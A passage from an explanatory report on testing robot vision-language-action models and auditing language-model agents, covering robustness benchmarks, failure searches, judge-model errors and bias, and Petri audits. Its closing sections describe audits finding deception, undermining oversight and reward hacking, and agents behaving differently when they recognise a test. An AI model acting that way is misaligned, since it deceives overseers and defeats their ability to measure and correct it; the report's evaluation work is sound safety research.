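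Rounding a failing input is an easy mistake. The stopping vehicle crashes when it starts from 4.0052 metres but stops safely from 4.005 metres, the same distance rounded to the nearest millimetre. Another team testing the rounded distance would see no crash and reasonably conclude that the report was wrong.

Most of this takes little effort to record if the software does it automatically. Gimitest, the policy-testing tool by Gross and colleagues, can log every run and works with several common simulators, and researchers have used it in a replication study. VNN-COMP goes further than most published experiments because its organisers run every tool themselves and publish the benchmarks, result files and scoring scripts. In 2026 they also released the evaluation platform, so a team can now rerun the tests on its own server.

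## Policies too large to verify: robots and language-model agents

A vision-language-action model controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate". A language-model agent reads text and acts through software tools, for example by editing files or running programs. Both run in a closed loop, like the policies in earlier sections. They are far larger than the controllers that verifiers can handle, so nearly everything people know about their failures comes from running them.

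### Why the proofs don't carry over

Bak and Tran proved a property of whole encounters for the ACAS Xu networks, which have 13,000 parameters each. The largest controller of known size in the 2026 verification competition has 203,000. OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, has about 7 billion, or 34,000 times as many. The competition also includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but each proof about it concerns one label for one image.

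The number of inputs is as much of an obstacle as the number of parameters. Bak and Tran's method, which runs the network once per grid cell, works for a network of any size, but only if it has few inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and allowing only two values for each would give more than $10^{45,000}$ cells.

A proof about whole runs also needs equations for the environment. Nobody has usable equations for how crumpled cloth moves when a gripper pulls it or how a person will answer an agent's email.

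The specification is also a problem, because part of it is in words, and signal temporal logic works only with quantities that a program can compute. A simulator stores the positions of the bowl and the plate, so it can compute whether one is on the other. With a real robot, a person or another model has to judge this from the camera images. A requirement such as "do not deceive the user" has no obvious quantity to compute. Manganaris and colleagues remark that the added complexity that made learned robot policies useful also seems to limit how confident anyone can be in them.

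### Changing one thing at a time

LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. Many vision-language-action models complete these tasks in over 90% of runs. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on the same tasks after changing one of seven things: the camera's position, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise or the layout of the objects. A run failed if the robot didn't complete the task. The table gives the success rates of four of the models in percent.

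| Model | No change | Camera | Starting pose | Wording | Lighting | Background | Noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |

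Moving the camera lowered the success rate by an average of 62 percentage points across all ten models, and changing the starting pose lowered it by 60. A tester who moved the camera would see π0 fail within a run or two, whereas random testing can easily miss the spike in the stopping example.

Rewording the instruction lowered success rates by only 25 points on average, partly because the models were ignoring the instruction. To check for this, Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, and its success rate hardly changed on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. They then asked the models for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the robots often still went for the original object. A test that changes the wording but keeps the meaning can't distinguish a model that understands the instruction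 from one that ignores it, so it needs a companion test in which the right behaviour changes too.

The test is fixed, so later results can be compared with earlier ones, and newer models score higher. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that the newer model π0.5 averages 84.6% across the seven changes, compared with 71.4% for OpenVLA-OFT. *StellaVLA* (2026) reports 85.1% for a model that receives a structured demonstration of the task along with the instruction.

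An average over seven changes can still hide a severe weakness to one of them. The model introduced in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* ranked fourth of fourteen overall. Changes to the lighting, background and image noise each lowered its success rate by less than 2 points, but moving the camera cut it to 9.8%. Because the test is public, developers can also design for its seven changes, and a high score is then weaker evidence that a model would handle an eighth.

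### Searching for hard scenes

Other researchers let a program choose the scenes. Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *FATE-VLA*, searched over which of seven objects a simulated robot had to pick up, where it lay and which way it faced. After each run, their program retrains a small model that predicts failure from the scene. One version of the search gives each candidate scene the score

$$\alpha\, p + (1-\alpha)\, d, \qquad \alpha = \min(0.85,\ i/N),$$

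where $p$ is the predicted chance of failure, $d$ is the distance from the nearest scene already tested, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $i$ is the number of the current test out of $N$. With 200 tests, the search mostly spreads its scenes out at first. From the 170th test on, the predicted chance of failure counts for 85% of the score. Another version picks the most distant candidate that the small model expects to fail.

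The table shows the percentage of test scenes that each model failed, averaged over ten repetitions of 200 tests. The last column uses the best version of the guided search for each model, so it slightly overstates how well the guided search performs.

| Model | Random scenes | Spread-out scenes | Best guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 36.7 | 38.0 | 60.0 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 65.3 |
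| π0 | 54.0 | 55.5 | 73.7 |
| OpenVLA | 95.3 | 95.7 | 97.5 |

Spreading the scenes out hardly helped, so the gain came from predicting failure. Kanwal and colleagues describe GR00T-N1.6's success rate as dropping from 64.4% to 34.7%, but the policy did not change. The lower figure is its success rate on the scenes the search picked, and it would overstate how often the robot fails in use, just as an unweighted crash count from importance sampling would.

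The search also found many more failures, but not many more kinds of failure. For GR00T-N1.6, random testing had already produced failures with 95.7% of the objects, and the guided search raised this to 97.1% at best. When a policy fails a third of its tests, finding a failure is easy, but choosing failures the developer can learn from is harder.

*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searches for failures by varying 25 numbers that define a scene, including the positions of the objects, the camera and the light, and the colour of the table. If a new scene no longer matches the instruction, for example because the "bowl next to the plate" is now far from the plate, a solver moves the objects as little as possible to restore the match. The policy then attempts each scene four times.

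Like the quality-diversity searches for smaller policies, this one keeps hard scenes of many different kinds, on a grid of 100 by 100 cells. To define the cells without features chosen by people, the program records the activity in one of the policy's last layers at the start of a run and compresses it to two numbers. Two scenes count as different if the policy's first reaction to them differs, regardless of how they look to a person. The two numbers capture only about half of the variation in that activity, so they miss some real differences.

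Zhao and colleagues give a score of zero to any scene in which all four attempts fail, because the task may have become impossible and because they need successful attempts to retrain the policy. But this rule also discards the most reliable failures. The stopping vehicle crashes every time it starts from 4.01 metres, so this search would discard that start.

All figures are success rates in percent. The results for found scenes cover only those that Zhao and colleagues kept out of the retraining.

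| Policy | Default tasks, before | Found scenes, before | Found scenes, after retraining | Default tasks, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 96.8 | 54.8 | 56.1 | 89.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.2 | 47.2 | 69.1 | 93.8 |
| π0.5 | 98.4 | 38.0 | 81.8 | 95.6 |

A scene counted as found only if the policy had succeeded in one, two or three of its four attempts, so its success rate there had to be between 25% and 75%. The fall from the first column to the second therefore mostly reflects this selection rule. The gain from retraining is more informative. It ranges from 44 points for π0.5 to almost nothing for π0-FAST. Retraining also made all three policies slightly worse at the default tasks, especially π0-FAST.

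Zhao and colleagues also sampled scenes evenly from the whole permitted range. Of about 800 such scenes, an average of 179 met the rule for π0.5, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and none for π0-FAST, because the policies failed every attempt at most of the others. Random sampling estimates a failure rate well, but here it provides almost nothing to train on.

### Checking against real robots

Trials on real robots are slow. Zhao and colleagues tested four policies on a real arm, running each policy 20 times on each of two tasks. At up to three minutes per trial, this could take eight hours. They compared the retrained policies with the original, so the trials don't show whether scenes that were hard in the simulator are also hard on the real arm.

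*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) did check that kind of prediction, using two policies that act on camera images, though neither was a vision-language-action model. One of them succeeded in about 65% of ordinary trials. Raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres cut this to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made hardly any difference. Few people would have guessed that table height mattered more, since the training data included objects in many positions.

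Their method predicts such drops without running the robot. An image-editing model changes photographs from the start of ordinary runs, for example by adding a person or changing the background. For each edited image, a program measures how far the policy's internal activity is from its activity on ordinary images, and flags the image if the distance exceeds a threshold. The predicted success rate is

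$$R_f \approx 1 - \alpha_f,$$

where $\alpha_f$ is the share of images with change $f$ that the program flags. The threshold is set so that the formula gives the right answer for ordinary images. If the policy normally succeeds 65% of the time, the program must flag 35% of those.

Majumdar and colleagues tested twelve changes in more than 500 real trials. The predictions were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other, which is accurate enough to choose which conditions to test first on the real robot. But the method uses only the first image, so it can't detect failures that a policy's own actions cause later, as with the stopping vehicle, whose first reading of 8.02 metres looks ordinary.

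A video model can predict the rest of the run. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, fine-tuned Google's video generator Veo on robot recordings to predict what the robot's four cameras will show after each movement. The policy acts on the predicted images, so it can be tested in a closed loop without physics equations. They then rebuilt the edited scenes in the laboratory, and ran more than 1,600 real trials across the whole study.

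For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would reduce success the most, a changed background less, and distracting toys the least. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, though it was calculated from only a handful of points. Predicted success rates were lower than the real ones, so the simulator is better for ranking than for estimating how often a robot will fail. It also makes mistakes, such as showing an object appearing from nowhere. Each run lasts only eight seconds, and people still have to judge the videos.

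Its most useful results may be the unsafe behaviours, since nobody would want to discover those on hardware. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors. Both behaviours happened again when the researchers set up the scenes with real props. An oracle that checks only whether the robot completed the task would pass the second run, because the laptop was closed. The paper presents these as examples, so they don't indicate how often a predicted danger turns out to be real.

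### Checking recorded runs against rules

A regulator may have no access to a policy's weights or its simulator, only to recordings of what it did. Sakano, An and colleagues (2025), in *ROVER*, check such recordings against rules in signal temporal logic. One of their rules for a car in a racing game is that whenever it leaves the track, it must return within 60 time steps:

$$\square\,\big(\text{off track} \Rightarrow \lozenge_{[0,60]}\ \text{on track}\big).$$

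A program computes the robustness value of each run for each rule, then reports the average, the worst value, and the average among runs that broke the rule. The developer uses these figures to adjust the reward and retrain. The calculation does not depend on the size of the policy, so the same check would work on a model with billions of parameters if someone can extract quantities such as "on track" from the recording.

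Sakano and colleagues tried this on the racing game and on a small wheeled robot in simulation, with 100 runs of each policy.

| Rule | Runs obeying it, before | After retraining | Worst value, before | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car: stay below the speed limit | 30% | 83% | −12 | −10 |
| Car: return to the track within 60 steps | 8% | 99% | −19 | −19 |
| Car: don't accelerate during a sharp turn | 87% | 95% | −2.14 | −2.14 |
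| Robot: end a sharp turn within 50 steps | 9% | 36% | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Robot: reach the goal within 800 steps | 18% | 54% | −1.66 | −0.88 |
| Robot: move away from an obstacle within 50 steps | 45% | 67% | −0.23 | −0.22 |

The paper gives the average improvement as 43.8 percentage points, but the figures in its tables average 39.5. The improvement is large either way, but a regulator should look at the worst values as well as the share of runs that pass. After retraining, the car returned to the track in time in 99 of 100 runs, but in the remaining run it broke the rule as badly as it ever had.

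Sakano and colleagues call this verification, but it proves nothing about unrecorded runs. One violation in 100 runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true violation rate of up to 4.7%, and that limit applies only to the same track under the same conditions. They state that their method doesn't address coverage or rare events.

A recording can also satisfy a rule without testing it. A run with no sharp turns cannot break the rule about sharp turns, so a car that only ever drove straight would score 100%. A regulator who receives recordings from a developer should therefore ask who chose them and how many include the situation that triggers each rule.

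### Auditing agents with other models

Even listing the situations a language-model agent might face is hard. A test might be a long conversation in which the agent can read a company's email and comes across evidence of fraud. Writing such a test by hand takes hours, and so does reading what the agent did.

Automated auditing gives both jobs to other language models. The AI company Anthropic released a tool for it with the report Anthropic's *Petri* (2025). An audit has four steps:

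1. A researcher describes in ordinary words what to investigate. This description is called a seed instruction.
2. An auditor model invents a suitable situation and plays it out with the model under test over several turns.
3. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it for several kinds of worrying behaviour, such as deception.
4. People read the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

The auditor acts as both the simulator and the search method, and the judge acts as the oracle. In the first trial, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models and found cases of deception, undermining human oversight and helping people with harmful requests. In *Petri 2.0* (2026), Anthropic added 70 scenarios and reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had used the tool in its research. Anthropic has used Petri in assessing every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. According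 to IT Brief New Zealand, Petri covers a wider range of behaviours, while a companion tool called Bloom examines particular behaviours in more depth.

A fixed list of seed instructions lets researchers compare models and repeat the comparison when a new one comes out. The comparison is less controlled than replaying a recorded start in a simulator, because the auditor reacts to each model's responses, so each model faces a slightly different test. Detecting small differences also takes many runs. Suppose one model misbehaves in 2% of runs and another in 4%. With one run per model for each of 111 instructions, the standard error of the difference would be 2.3 percentage points, larger than the difference itself. It would take nearly 600 runs per model to make the difference twice its standard error.

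The judge also makes errors. Suppose 10 of 10,000 transcripts contain deception, and the judge flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. It would flag 9 real cases and about 100 harmless ones. People reading the flagged transcripts would catch the false alarms, but they could find the tenth case only by also reading transcripts the judge had passed. To trust a rate from a judge, a reader needs to know how often its labels match human labels on both the flagged and the passed transcripts.

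Some of the judge's errors may favour particular models. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Petri's judges are often built on the same underlying models they grade, and may share their biases. If a judge graded models related to it more leniently, it could rank two developers' models in the wrong order even if it was right about most transcripts. Running the audit again with the same judge would repeat the error, just as the two verifiers that shared a library both accepted the same false proofs. A judge from another developer is a better check, though models from different developers may also share blind spots.

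### People and automated search

People still decide which kinds of failure Petri tests for. An auditor can try far more variations of an idea than a person could, but if the instructions don't cover some kind of failure, the auditor may never test for it, and the judge may have no category in which to score it. The adversaries in Go could find weaknesses that nobody had described because the rules of the game determine who wins, but no such rules determine whether an agent has failed in a conversation.

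Two of the robot studies tested the same model, OpenVLA-OFT, and comparing them shows what each approach can miss. Fei and colleagues followed up a suspicion with a simple experiment and discovered that the model could ignore its instructions. Zhao and colleagues' search could not have found this with any number of runs, because it kept each task's instruction fixed. But it found hundreds of hard scenes by adjusting 25 numbers at once, which no person would have done. The two studies had different aims and budgets, so their results don't establish which approach is more efficient.

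Comparing human attackers with automated search on the same agent requires a stated budget, and the result can depend on whether that budget is measured in hours or attempts. Suppose 5% of a person's attempts succeed, at six attempts an hour, and 0.1% of a program's succeed, at 1,000 an hour. In ten hours, the program would average ten successes and the person three. In 100 attempts each, the person would average five and the program would probably have none. The comparison by attempts matters more if real attackers can make only a few before someone notices them, and the comparison by hours matters more if they can try as often as they like unnoticed.

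It makes sense to pass results between human testers and automated search, because people tend to miss failures that take thousands of tries to find, and the search tends to miss those that its instructions and judge don't cover. People can turn an odd transcript into a new seed instruction, much as the Go expert learned the cyclic attack from the trained adversary's games.

### When the policy recognises the test

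The stopping vehicle crashes from 4.01 metres whether or not it is being tested, but a language model may behave differently if it notices signs that a situation is artificial, such as an implausible company or an email that fits the plot too neatly. The test results may then not show how the model behaves outside tests.

Every failure rate in this report assumes that the policy would act the same way in use, and an agent that behaves differently when it recognises a test breaks that assumption. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 2% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. Auditors would measure a failure rate of 0.2%, and more runs of the same kind would make that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 2%. They would also have a 14% chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 runs, in which case the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.3%,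 still far below the true rate.

The obvious remedy is to make the tests more realistic, and Petri's second version includes changes meant to do this. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how well such a change works. Their "realism win rate" is higher when audit transcripts are harder to distinguish from records of real use. They audited coding agents for reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. The win rate was 4.6% with Petri's usual invented material. It rose to 32.8% when they gave the auditor real system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives), real tool definitions and real code.

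The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. This could mean that the models weren't adjusting their behaviour to the test, which would be reassuring about earlier audits of this kind. It could also mean that the improved tests were still too easy to recognise, since most of them still failed the comparison with real use. The result covers only reward hacking in coding tasks. A model might cheat on a programming exercise whether or not it thinks it is being watched, and still hide a deception that it expects people to punish.
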